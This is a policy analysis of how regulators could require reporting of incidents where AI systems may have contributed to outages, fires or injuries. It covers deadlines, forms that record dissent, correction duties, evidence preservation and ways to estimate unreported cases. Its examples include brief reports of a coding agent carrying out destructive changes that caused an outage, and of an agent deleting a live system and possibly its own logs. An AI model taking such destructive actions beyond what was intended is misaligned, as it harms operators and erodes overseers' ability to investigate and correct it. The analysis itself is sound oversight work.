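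In November 2026 a series of outages hit American banks, airlines and government systems. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank outages and one at the National Security Agency to badly installed security patches. AI models had been finding software flaws faster than staff could safely fix them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by one Anthropic model. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought the month's outages were probably unconnected.

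The table applies the five linking tests to the three cases, assuming that the published accounts are accurate.

| Test | Kiro, December 2025 | Wiki advice, March 2026 | Rushed patches, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes | Yes | Only if the look-back window reaches the scan that found the flaw |
| Association | Yes | Yes | Yes, if records link the patch to the AI finding |
| Suspicion | Yes, though Amazon might disagree | Yes | Yes |
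| But-for | Probably | Unclear, because the engineer might have made the same mistake unaided | Probably, because staff would not have installed that patch then |
| Main cause | No, on Amazon's account | No, on Amazon's account | No, if the main cause was poor testing |

The November patches produce an odd result under the but-for test, which is usually one of the stricter tests. The AI models may have been entirely right about the flaws, and the outages followed from what people did with that information. The AI Act would probably not count this as an incident or malfunction of the AI system. A regulator would still want to know, because the same thing was happening at several banks at once.

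The Kiro interruption would not have been reportable under any linking test, because the harm must also be large enough, and the failure of a spending tool in one region falls far below every harm threshold discussed so far. The case is useful because the same argument could follow a much larger outage, and because the public learned of it only when employees talked to a newspaper.

### When the clock starts

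In a hypothetical case where an AI controller contributes to a blackout on 1 March, a 15-day reporting deadline could fall in March or in June, depending on which event starts the 15 days.

| The clock starts at | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | 1 March | 16 March |
| The vendor's awareness of the harm | 4 March | 19 March |
| Reasonable belief that the controller contributed | 20 March | 4 April |
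| A finding of cause | 10 June | 25 June |

Counting the reporting deadline from the date of the harm is the easiest rule to audit, but it fails when the harm is discovered late. If a doctor finds a missed tumour eleven months after the scan, the deadline may have passed before anyone knew there was a tumour.

Starting the reporting clock when someone becomes aware of the harm works well for outages, fires and injuries, which people notice. The rule has to specify whose awareness counts. At a large company, an engineer may know about a failure within minutes and the legal department only weeks later. Starting the clock when anyone who runs or supervises the system learns of the harm would stop the company from postponing the deadline by holding back an internal email.

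A reasonable-belief standard fits a suspicion test, but it gives a company a reason not to investigate. A drafter can reduce this problem by requiring the company to check its AI logs within, say, 72 hours of any harm above the threshold, and by treating the company as knowing whatever that check would have shown.

Counting the reporting deadline from a finding of cause is the worst choice for disputed cases, because the dispute delays the report. The Camp Fire was missing from California's ignition data for over three years while an investigation stayed open.

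Two reporting periods would probably work best. The first starts when the organisation learns of harm above the threshold. The second starts when anyone there learns of an AI output that meets the linking test, however late. In the dying tree case, the utility would report the fire on its usual schedule. If it found four months later that the image model had passed the tree, it would have 15 days from that discovery to add this to its report.

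### The deadlines now in law

The rules in Europe, California and New York all start from what the reporter knows, but define that knowledge differently. The table also includes NIS2, which covers large utilities.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of the serious incident; the report is due at once when a causal link is established or reasonably likely | A complete report, with no fixed date |
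| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved | Updates every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| NIS2 | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Awareness of the significant incident | A final report within a month of the fuller notice |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the critical safety incident | The developer may amend its report |
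| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | None required |

The shorter AI Act deadlines apply to the worst harms, but the two-day limit in Article 73 also covers a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* adds that such a breach must also be a serious incident. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

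The EU code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Its five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model. As act legal explains, the provider's first report must give the dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence, response and recommendations, to the best of the provider's knowledge. It must also note any missing information. The root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses can come in a later report.

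The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a final report within 60 days of the incident being "resolved", which it defines as when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A company that denies its model was at fault may see nothing to correct, so a disputed incident could remain unresolved indefinitely. The authority would then receive an update every four weeks but no final report. A fixed final deadline would prevent this, and the report could list the cause as "disputed".

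The two American laws apply to far fewer events. SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models, and most of its "critical safety incidents" involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. None of the three disputes above would qualify on the published facts. SB 53 also shares a weakness with Article 73. A developer could know that people had died without having "discovered" a critical safety incident, because the definition requires the model to have played a part in the deaths.

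The effect of New York's shorter deadline depends on when the 72 hours start. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office described them as running from "determining" that an incident had occurred, which could be weeks after a developer reasonably believes one has. The state has since amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027. Anyone copying its deadline should use the "reasonable belief" wording from the 2025 bill.

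### Who has to report

After a blackout, no single organization can write a full account alone. The utility knows when the power failed and what its operators did. The software vendor knows which version was running and how it was configured. The company that developed the underlying model may be the only one that knows another customer has had the same failure.

Under the AI Act, the organisation using the system, known as the deployer, alerts the provider and takes over the reporting duty if the provider doesn't respond. This can be slow. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the deployer 24 hours to alert the provider, and the provider another 24 hours to answer. For a disruption of infrastructure, these two periods could use up the whole two-day limit:

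24 hours to tell the provider + 24 hours to wait for an answer = 48 hours

The deployer must also inform the market authorities, so they should get some notice in time. But the draft has the deployer inform them after the provider and the importer or distributor, and telling the authorities first would be safer.

For outages and fires, the party that sees the harm should file the initial report, since it knows first and usually has a reporting duty already. The report should name the AI system and its vendor. The authority can give the report a number and ask the vendor to add its evidence under the same number within a fixed time, perhaps ten days. This avoids counting one incident twice and lets the vendor disagree with the utility directly instead of through the utility's lawyers.

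Requiring each party to file a separate full report would catch more omissions, but it would cost more and create conflicting records that someone would have to reconcile. Naming a single reporter costs less but lets that party decide how the incident is described. The Kiro case shows that accounts can conflict even when one company holds all the evidence. Amazon developed the agent, used it and ran the service that failed, yet its account differed from that of its own employees.

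### Reports from other people

Employees, customers and researchers can report what a company has missed or would rather not mention. Under the EU code, signatories must give downstream developers, users and third parties a clear way to report incidents, and must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These reports go to the company, which then decides whether to tell the authority. SB 53 goes further by requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report to the state.

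Outsiders often have little evidence, some have a grudge, and competitors may report a company to gain an advantage. An authority should therefore treat an outside report as notice to the company rather than as a confirmed incident. The company would then have to file a report or explain why the event did not qualify, with the deadline running from when it received the notice. American crash reporting already works this way, since a news story can count as notice to a carmaker. If the Kiro interruption had been large enough to report, the deadline would have started running no later than when the newspaper asked the company about it.

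### A form that can hold a disagreement

As with outage reports, the initial report should ask only for what people can know early, and the final report should cover causes. A form for AI incidents also needs a way to record the system's role before people agree on how much that role mattered.

The easiest way is to describe what the system did without calling it a cause. A short list of options would cover most cases:

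- in use, part not yet known
- gave information or advice that a person acted on
- carried out an action itself
- failed to give a warning it was meant to give
- no part found

Amazon and its critics could probably have agreed that Kiro "carried out an action itself" and that an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice in March. The same wording fits the November patches, where AI models gave useful and possibly correct information. Describing the incidents this way would let a researcher find all three without accepting anyone's view of the cause.

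The form should include a separate field for the reporter's confidence that the system contributed. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that during the November outages the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters with "98 percent certainty" that they were not a cyberattack. Officials can evidently give a number early on. But AI could have contributed in some other way even if there was no attack, so the form needs a confidence level for each suspected cause. Broad bands such as under 10%, 10 to 50%, 50 to 90% and over 90% would be enough, because a figure of 37% would imply more knowledge than anyone has in the first week.

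Confidence levels also let a regulator check whether companies consistently understate AI involvement. Suppose companies put the chance of AI involvement at about 30% in each of 50 initial reports. If their estimates are sound, roughly 15 of the final reports should confirm AI involvement. If 30 do, the companies are understating its likelihood.

A report needs a separate field where the vendor, the operator and the staff who were present can record dissent. The following entries are a hypothetical report on the Kiro interruption, based on the published accounts.

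| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | AWS Cost Explorer unavailable in one region; reported duration 13 hours |
| AI system | Kiro coding agent, running with an engineer's permissions |
| Role | Carried out an action itself |
| What people did | Allowed the changes; used a role with broader permissions than expected; no second approval |
| Company's view of the cause | Misconfigured access controls; over 90% confident |
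| Dissent | Some employees consider the agent's decision a cause |
| Evidence held | Internal review of the incident; any logs of the agent's actions and permissions |

The report takes up less than a page, and staff can file it without first settling the dispute over whether AI caused the incident. A manager could still pressure staff to leave the dissent field blank, so they should be able to send their dissent directly to the authority.

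### The duty to correct

Early reports will contain mistakes, and some will exaggerate the AI system's part. Amazon's March document originally had a line blaming AI tools for a trend, and the deletion of that line could have been a cover-up or an honest correction. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) notes that both CNBC and the Financial Times saw the original wording. Amazon says AI tools were involved in only one of the incidents. If so, the line was too broad. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims.

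A regulator could tell justified corrections from unexplained deletions if companies had to keep the earlier text and give a date and reason for each change. The regulator would accept an entry such as "Removed: log review found AI tools in one incident of four" and ask about any deletion without a reason.

SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports but does not require them to. Companies may not volunteer corrections that embarrass them, so a rule should require a company to correct its report within a set time, such as 15 days, of learning that something important is wrong or incomplete. This duty must cover corrections that clear an AI system as well as those that implicate it. Withdrawing a suspicion should be as easy as raising one, or engineers will hesitate to raise them.

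The reporting duty should continue after the final report. If the parties still disagree about the cause when that report is due, they can file it as disputed. A new log or a similar failure elsewhere would reopen the report.

### Preserving the evidence

Article 73 bans altering an AI system before telling the authorities. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* applies this ban to any change that could harm the assessment, not just changes to the software. Examples include overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools.

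Article 73 doesn't prevent a provider from fixing a dangerous system immediately, because the provider only has to inform the authority first, not wait for permission. A short message before the repair would be enough. A good rule would also require the provider to save a copy of the system, its settings and its logs. If people are in immediate danger, the rule should let staff switch the system off first and send the message afterwards.

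The evidence may lie outside the AI system. In Amazon's March incident, the tool based its bad advice on an old wiki page. Correcting that page, the obvious repair, also removes the text an investigator would need to see why the tool went wrong. Keeping a copy of whatever the system read is therefore as important as keeping a copy of the system.

An agent can also destroy evidence itself. If it deletes and recreates an environment, any logs stored there may disappear too. Before anything goes wrong, companies should arrange to keep an agent's logs somewhere the agent has no permission to change.

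### Admissions, privilege and public access

The Commission's reporting forms include statements that filing is not an admission of fault. act legal compares this with reports of personal data breaches in the EU, which do not automatically lead to penalties, but says it is unclear whether the principle will hold for AI. Such statements stop a claimant from treating the act of reporting as a confession, but not from using the facts in the report. American law gives stronger protection in transport accidents by barring the use of the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

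Legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications with lawyers, can keep the most useful document from the regulator. After a serious incident, a company may have its lawyers commission the technical investigation so that it can argue the findings are privileged. Courts don't always accept this argument. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a technical report on its data breach to customers who were suing it. A law firm had arranged the report, but the court reasoned that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. Companies may respond to decisions like this by putting less in writing.

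A reporting rule can mostly avoid conflicts with legal privilege by asking for facts, such as logs, versions, times and test results, since privilege generally doesn't protect facts. Companies can keep their lawyers' opinions about liability private. The law should also provide that giving a document to the regulator does not waive privilege against everyone else. Otherwise, cautious lawyers will advise companies to hand over as little as possible.

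Deciding how much to make public is harder. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law but requires the state to publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Some secrecy is easy to justify. After an outage caused by a rushed patch, for example, attackers could use a full public report to find a flaw the company has not yet fixed. But if everything stayed secret, other users of the same system would not know about the risk, and outsiders could not check whether the regulator had acted.

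The public entry for an incident could reasonably include the date, place, harm, AI system, the system's role and whether the cause is disputed, but omit security details and personal information. The company could ask to keep more confidential by giving a reason and an expiry date. In small cases, even this short entry may be unfair to a careful company, which is another reason to publish it alongside comparable incidents that didn't involve AI.

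### Should the law protect companies that report?

The case for protection is that companies usually know about incidents first, and a report can expose them to lawsuits and penalties. Let L be the cost of that exposure, F the penalty for failing to report, and q the probability that the authority discovers an unreported incident anyway. A company that cares only about money will report if:

L < q × (L + F), which means F > L × (1 − q) ÷ q

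The amounts below are invented.

| Cost of exposure (L) | Chance of discovery (q) | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million |
| $1 million | 50% | $1 million |
| $200,000 | 10% | $1.8 million |
| $200,000 | 50% | $200,000 |

SB 53 caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, which would be far too low to make reporting worthwhile in the first row. Legal protection lowers L, but raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% helps even more in this example. That strengthens the case for outside reports and for comparing AI reports with outage records. Companies also worry about their reputation and their relationship with the regulator, which can encourage or discourage reporting.

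The accountability objection is that protection can let companies use reports to avoid liability. If a utility ignored repeated warnings about an AI controller and people died in the resulting blackout, filing a form on time should not reduce what it owes their families. Protection could also make companies less careful, since reporting a failure would remove part of its cost. This objection is strongest where the harm is serious and the company knew of the danger.

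A rule can meet both concerns by protecting the report and leaving the company's conduct open to challenge. A claimant could not quote the company's early guess about the cause in court, but could still obtain the logs and question the engineers. A company that reported late, lied or destroyed evidence would lose the protection. Aviation also limits protection by type of event. An American pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI rule could similarly offer the most protection for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate and regulators have few other sources of information.

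Individual employees need protection even if their company gets none. SB 53 forbids developers of advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, but it mainly covers staff whose job is to manage those risks. The form is meant to record dissent from people like an engineer who watched a coding agent delete a live system, but SB 53 might not protect that engineer.

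It also helps if the people who learn from reports aren't the ones who punish. The NTSB investigates crashes but can't fine anyone. The United States may get a similar board for computer failures. Lawmakers proposed one during the November outages, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies would probably speak more freely to a board that couldn't penalise them, provided that it could still demand their logs.

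## A complete rule applied to an outage, a fire and an injury

The model rule below combines the choices from the earlier sections. It is an original illustration that no authority has adopted or tested, and its numbers are starting points for drafters.

### The model rule

1. The rule covers AI systems that recommend, rank, inspect or act. An organisation relies on an output until somebody makes a new observation of the same equipment, place or person.
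2. Severe harm means a death, a permanent disability, an outage of at least 50,000 customer-hours, an outage of any length that affects 500,000 customers, or a fire that does more than $200,000 of damage. The organisation must report it if an AI system was in use there in the previous 24 hours, or if the organisation still relied on an AI output about the equipment, place or person involved.
3. Lesser harm means an injury that causes or lengthens a hospital stay, an outage of at least 15,000 customer-hours, or a fire that travels more than one metre. The organisation must report it if an AI system may have contributed. It must assume so if staff followed the system's advice about the equipment that failed, or if the system gave a reassuring answer about the injured person or a suspected source of the harm. Evidence can rule out a contribution, but a person's agreement with the system cannot.
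4. The organisation using the system must check and save its AI records within 72 hours of learning of either kind of harm. The vendor adds its own evidence within ten days of the initial report.
5. The initial report is due within the same 72 hours for severe harm. For lesser harm, it is due 15 days after anyone in the organisation learns that the system may have contributed. It describes what the system and the people did, without deciding the cause.
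6. The final report is due within 180 days of learning of the harm. It states the system's role, the other suspected causes, the confidence in each and any dissent. "Disputed" and "undetermined" are acceptable answers. The organisation must correct important errors within 15 days of finding them.
7. Every quarter, the organisation sends the regulator its counts of both kinds of harm, with and without AI involvement, and the regulator compares the rates.

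The rule accepts a looser link for severe harm because such incidents are few and missing one is more serious. The $200,000 figure comes from California, where a utility must file a separate incident report on any fire that does more than $200,000 in damage, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). The 180 days allow for a slow investigation. After a substation failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Exponent, the engineering consultancy that wrote *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), delivered its evaluation of the direct cause on 5 May, 136 days later.

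The rule deliberately doesn't require the regulator to investigate every report. Safety staff at California's utility regulator had a policy, still in force in 2014, of investigating every incident that utilities reported, and the reports were becoming a burden on them. Partly for that reason, the regulator stopped requiring fire reports, according to a California Senate (2014) background paper. The year after it stopped, wildfires devastated Southern California, and downed power lines caused several of the worst.

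### An outage after an accepted recommendation

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses an AI tool called GridOptions to find ways of rerouting power before a line overloads. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool shows operators several plans with their advantages and drawbacks, and that the operators choose and carry out the switching themselves. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, reports that similar tools are partly developed and in operation at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States.

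GridOptions plans up to a day ahead. The tool in this invented case works closer to real time, as ERCOT envisages for the Texas grid in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), so an operator could plausibly accept its suggestion in a hurry. Koster (2025) observed TenneT's control room and, in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes operators with shrinking safety margins, less time to compare options and information scattered across many systems.

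| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17:40 | The tool predicts an overload on line A and offers three plans. The operator accepts the first. |
| 17:52 | The switching moves power to line B. Someone has set a relay there too low, so it disconnects the line, and 62,000 customers lose power. |
| 19:12 | Power returns to all of them. |
| 23:52 | The first federal report is due. |
| 17:52, three days later | The final federal report and the model rule's initial report are due. |
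| About six months later | The model rule's final report is due. |

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector. The main existing duty is therefore to file the federal outage form. The utility must file it within six hours because more than 50,000 customers were without power for over an hour. A loss of 300 megawatts would have cut the deadline to one hour, but this outage falls below that threshold if the customers were using 190 megawatts.

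Staff would probably tick "operator action", as in the similar outage discussed earlier. They could still mention the tool in the 72-hour narrative, where the U.S. Department of Energy asks for preliminary results from any investigation.

Under the model rule, the outage counts as severe harm:

62,000 customers × 80 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 82,700 customer-hours

The utility must report the outage because the tool was in use, regardless of what its engineers think of the relay. The first form would give the tool's version, all three plans, the operator's choice and the time the relay tripped. It would list the tool's role as "gave information or advice that a person acted on", with 50 to 90% confidence that it contributed. The form should include the two rejected plans because, without them, nobody can later tell whether the tool had also offered a safer option.

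By the final report, engineers have simulated the evening and found that the district would have kept its power if the switching had not happened or if the relay had been set correctly. The switching and the incorrect relay setting were therefore both necessary for the outage, and the confidence rises to over 90%.

They also find that the tool had read the relay's intended setting from a database that didn't match the device. All three plans would have failed in the same way. The useful fix is to compare the database with the relays at every substation, which staff might not think of if the record said only "operator action".

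Some AI systems act without an operator's approval. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid operator, describes an AI tool that decides how much control energy (reserve power that balances supply and demand) the grid needs and activates it automatically. If a tool like that caused the outage, its role would be "carried out an action itself". The log would then have to record what the tool did and what information it acted on, because no operator could explain the choice.

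### A small fire with no agreed cause

Utilities use AI to look for dangerous trees. Overstory assesses vegetation near power lines from satellite images (Scientific American), and its software suggests what to trim and how often (Carrier Management, 2025). PG&E has used satellite images of vegetation along its local lines since 2024. It tried the same around its transmission towers but can't yet rely on the images to guide clearing there, because it needs a better way to tell dead vegetation from bare soil.

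PG&E also has a computer-vision model called Waldo that looks for risky connectors in photographs of its poles. Filsinger Energy Partners reports that in tests, the model's precision for the three riskiest types was between 79% and 94%. Precision doesn't measure how many risky connectors the model missed, which is what matters in this case.

The invented fire develops over seven months:

- **March:** an image model marks an oak beside a power line as low risk.
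- **September:** an inspector is due to walk the line, but the utility sends its crews to high-risk sections first and postpones this one.
- **14 October:** a limb falls, and a fire travels four metres before a crew puts it out. Staff find the limb and a broken connector on the ground but can't tell which failed first. They record the cause as undetermined.

The postponed visit explains the seven-month gap. PG&E schedules a second patrol about six months after the routine one, so a person would normally have had a chance to see the tree. But utilities are starting to move away from fixed schedules. T&D World's *LiDAR and AI Reshape Risk Management for Seattle City Light* describes one that wants to set priorities by risk instead. In such a system, a wrong "low risk" score can both leave the tree standing and delay the inspection that would have caught the mistake.

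Four metres is an ordinary size for a fire of this kind. In 2025, 58 fires from PG&E's equipment in high-threat areas travelled more than a metre, and 41 of them burned no more than a quarter of an acre. An undetermined cause is less typical. The monitors reviewed 39 investigation reports, and only one listed the cause as unknown.

California's existing rule requires an entry in the utility's yearly ignition data. When PG&E wrote its 2020 plan, it had to submit that data by 1 April. The regulator might therefore wait more than five months for a spreadsheet entry that wouldn't mention the image model.

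PG&E's plan covers fires that "may be associated with" its equipment, but SDG&E (2019), San Diego's utility, describes the same rule as covering fires that are "electric in origin". A cautious employee could read the second wording as excluding a fire whose origin nobody has determined, and so might not report it.

Under the model rule, this is lesser harm. The utility searches its AI records by pole number and finds the March result on 16 October. The limb is a suspected source of the fire and the AI model's result for the tree was reassuring, so the utility has to assume the model may have contributed and report by 31 October. On the first form, the utility would write "in use, part not yet known", name the connector as another suspected cause and give 10 to 50% confidence that the model contributed. It would also include the March photograph and the decision to postpone the patrol.

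If a laboratory finds that the connector had failed before the limb fell, the utility would change the entry to "no part found" in its final report. An arborist might instead see obvious decay in the March photograph, which would support "failed to give a warning it was meant to give". If the connector is too badly burnt to examine, the cause stays undetermined, and the utility reports that.

Even obvious decay would not settle the but-for question, because a tree can stand for a long time after it is flagged. In February 2026, PG&E had about 167,000 unresolved obstacles to vegetation work, such as missing environmental permits, and about 24% of them had lasted more than 360 days. The final report should include how long the utility was taking to remove flagged trees in that area.

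Searching the records for every fire would take little time. PG&E's equipment started 879 fires of all sizes in 2025. If each search took half an hour, the total would be about 440 hours a year, though the half hour is an invented figure.

The quarterly comparison would be less useful for fires. At 58 fires a year, an average quarter has 14.5, and the control limit from the section on late harm would be about 26. The number of fires would have to rise by almost 80% in one quarter to cross that limit. The regulator would do better to combine data from several utilities or compare whole fire seasons.

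### A patient ranked too low

Hospitals use triage software to help decide who needs care first. TriageGO, which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed, estimates a patient's risk from information that staff record on arrival. It then suggests an urgency level, which the nurse can accept or change.

In the invented case, a woman comes to an emergency department at 21:00 on a Monday with stomach pain. The model ranks her as low urgency, and the nurse accepts the ranking. A doctor sees her at midnight, agrees that the problem looks minor and sends her home. On Wednesday night she returns with a burst appendix, has surgery two days later than she should have, and stays in hospital for nine days. She recovers fully.

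The existing reporting duties apply only if American regulators class the software as a medical device. In that case, the hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days of learning that the software may have contributed to a serious injury, and the manufacturer then normally has 30 days to report to the FDA.

The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage of patients as a high-risk use, and the longer hospital stay would count as serious harm to health. From December 2027, the provider of a newly marketed system could therefore have to report the injury within 15 days, unless the software is also a medical device and the injury is reported to the device regulators instead. The doctor's agreement would not by itself remove these duties, but it gives everyone involved an easy reason to overlook the software.

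The model rule tries to remove that reason. The hospital keeps a daily list of patients whom it admits within three days of sending them home, and the woman appears on it on Thursday. Staff check the triage log on Friday and find the low ranking, so the initial report is due 15 days later. It would say:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Burst appendix; surgery two days late; nine days in hospital |
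| Role of the AI system | Gave information or advice that a person acted on |
| What people did | The nurse accepted the ranking; the doctor examined the patient and sent her home |
| Other suspected causes | Few symptoms at the first visit; a crowded department |
| Confidence that the system contributed | 10 to 50% |

The final report depends largely on what "agreed" meant. If the doctor saw the ranking and decided against a scan partly because of it, the model may have contributed to the whole two-day delay. If the doctor never opened that screen, the ranking probably affected only the three-hour wait. The software's access log could help show whether the doctor opened it. A panel of doctors could also read the notes from Monday without seeing the ranking. If most of them would have ordered a scan, the ranking becomes a more plausible explanation for the first doctor's unusual choice, though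 the panel couldn't prove that it changed the doctor's mind.

The confidence may well stay at 10 to 50%, and the quarterly counts matter more here than for the fire. Suppose a group of hospitals uses the model to rank 40,000 patients as low urgency in a quarter, and 200 of them would normally return and need admission within three days. The control limit is:

200 + 3 × √200 ≈ 242

If 260 patients return, 60 more than expected, the regulator has good reason to examine the model. The excess is only about 23% of the total, too little to attribute any one case to the model, but it could lead the hospitals to change how the model ranks stomach pain.

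### The three cases under each linking test

The table ignores the size of the harm and assumes that the records survive.

| Test | Outage | Fire | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes | No, unless the look-back window is at least seven months | Yes, if the window is at least two days |
| Association | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspicion | Yes, unless engineers stop at the relay | Depends on who looks at the March result | Depends on whether staff think beyond the doctor |
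| But-for | Yes, after a simulation | Not shown | Not shown |
| Main cause | No, probably the relay | Not shown | No, probably the doctor's decision |
| Model rule | Initial report within 72 hours | Initial report 17 days after the fire | Initial report about 17 days after the return visit |

An association test alone would catch all three cases and is simpler than the model rule, but it would produce too many reports. A triage model ranks every patient, so the test would cover anyone who arrived by that route and later had a longer hospital stay, including patients the model correctly ranked as urgent. The model rule excludes those patients because the system gave no reassuring answer about them.

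The assumption in clause 3 also makes the suspicion test stricter than the FDA's, because a particular kind of log entry meets it even if the engineer or doctor who finds the entry isn't suspicious. This will produce some reports about models that made no error, since a tree can look healthy in March and still lose a limb in October.

### When the patient goes to another hospital

The model rule works badly if the woman goes to a different hospital on Wednesday. The second hospital treats the burst appendix but has no record of the triage model and no duty to report, because it wasn't using the system. The first hospital has the log but never learns of the harm. Its quarterly count improves slightly because she did not come back after it sent her home.

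One remedy is to require the second hospital to notify the first whenever it admits a patient whom the other sent home within the previous three days. The first hospital would then check its triage log. With invented figures for a region where this happens 12,000 times a year:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 12,000 notices and log checks, 20 minutes each at $100 an hour | $400,000 |
| 100 extra initial and final reports at $2,000 each | $200,000 |
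| Total | $600,000 |

If the model contributed in 25 of the 100 reported cases, finding each of those 25 costs $24,000. At the earlier illustrative value of $40,000 per such case, the remedy is worthwhile, but it would cost more than it gained if there were fewer than 15 such cases. It also reduces patients' privacy, because the first hospital learns about treatment that a patient may have deliberately sought elsewhere.

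Where hospitals already share electronic records, software could match the visits and search the triage logs. If the notices and checks then cost almost nothing, the only remaining cost would be the $200,000 for the reports, which five real cases a year would justify.

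## Checking whether the rule catches what it should

A regulator can't tell from reports alone how many incidents went unreported. One that adopted the model rule would have to look for the missing cases, and the cheapest way to start is with records that someone else already keeps.

### Matching reports against other records

The regulator can check for missing reports against an outside source. For outages, it can use EAGLE-I, which totals customers without power from utilities' public maps. Insurance claims could serve the same purpose for fires, and hospital admissions for injuries. Staff list every event in the source that crosses the harm threshold, look for a report of each one, and ask the organisation about any that are missing. If the source lists 80 large outages and utilities reported 72 of them, the reporting rate is 90%.

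Deciding what counts as one event is the hard part. A storm can produce thousands of separate faults in a utility's records but only one report. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Extracting Resilience Events from Utility Outage Data*, put two outages in the same event if they overlap in time and lie within 10 kilometres of each other. They count only the first three hours of each outage when testing for overlap, so that one very long repair doesn't join two storms. Events can still grow through chains of neighbouring outages, so a moving storm is counted as one event.

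In Massachusetts data from 2013 to 2023, the ten largest events found this way all corresponded to major storms, including three in March 2018. In another example, grouping by time alone merged 1,266 outages into one event, while grouping by location as well split them into 174 events. EAGLE-I has only county totals, so there the method links neighbouring counties instead. Ahmad and Dobson have not established that the method works for wildfires. A regulator would also have to adapt it to the reporting rule's own definition of one event, or the comparison would produce false gaps.

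EAGLE-I depends on the utilities' own maps, so a utility whose map fails may be missing from both records. *Down for Failure* (Bayat, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) tested whether home internet connections, which utilities don't control, could be used to detect power cuts. These connections usually respond to a test signal unless the power is off. The researchers repeatedly tested selected connections and inferred a power cut when customers of every internet provider in a county dropped out together. During Hurricane Florence, their results matched the utilities' reports 90% of the time, and errors in the utilities' data may explain some of the mismatches. The method assumes that few homes have backup batteries, which would need checking again today.

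This kind of matching tests whether utilities report outages, but not whether they correctly report an AI system's part in them. To check that, the regulator needs people who know the software, such as the vendor's support staff, employees and customers. In a study by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. A regulator that searched only automatic alerts could miss many cases.

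### Estimating what two lists both missed

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the events on neither. Let N be the true number of events. List A contains a of them, list B contains b, and m appear on both. If B found its events independently of A, then B's events are a fair sample of all events. The share of B's events that A also has should therefore be close to A's share of the total:

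m ÷ b ≈ a ÷ N

Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen formula, which biologists use to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

N ≈ a × b ÷ m

The 2009 outage counts from Fisher and colleagues provide an example. The Department of Energy's list and NERC's shared 22 large outages, and each had some that the other lacked (nine and three), so they contained 31 and 25:

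N ≈ 31 × 25 ÷ 22 ≈ 35

The two lists together contain 34 large outages, so they appear to have missed about one. By this estimate, the department's list had 88% of all large outages and NERC's had 71%. Because the counts are small, the true total could be as high as about 38 through chance alone.

The true total could well be higher than the estimate, because the two lists shared reports. Utilities had to send NERC every event they reported to the department, and the department accepted NERC's form in place of its own. A single filing could therefore put an outage on both lists. These shared filings raise m, the formula's denominator, and so lower the estimate.

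Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of the 22 shared outages reached NERC only because of the duty to copy. Without those copies, NERC would have had 13 outages, 10 of them shared:

N ≈ 31 × 13 ÷ 10 ≈ 40

That would mean six missing outages instead of one. If everything on NERC's list had been a copy, the formula would have estimated zero missing outages, however many were absent from both lists. The department's staff told Fisher and colleagues that they did not know how many events went unreported.

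Two lists can also overlap too much without any copying, because everyone notices the largest outages and both lists miss the same obscure ones. Separate estimates for larger and smaller outages reduce this problem. Matching errors make the overlap too small, which raises the estimate. If typing mistakes had kept staff from recognising two of the 22 pairs, the estimate would have risen to 39. Somebody should therefore check near-matches by hand before using the formula.

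A regulator could apply the same method to AI incidents. If hospitals reported 40 injuries involving triage software, insurers received 25 claims that mentioned it, and 10 injuries appeared in both, the estimated total would be 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100, so the hospitals would have reported 40%. This works only if the software was involved in the cases on each list, because a mistaken entry seldom appears on both lists and so inflates the total. Both lists should record how the filer learned of the injury, so that the regulator can remove claims that began with a hospital's report.

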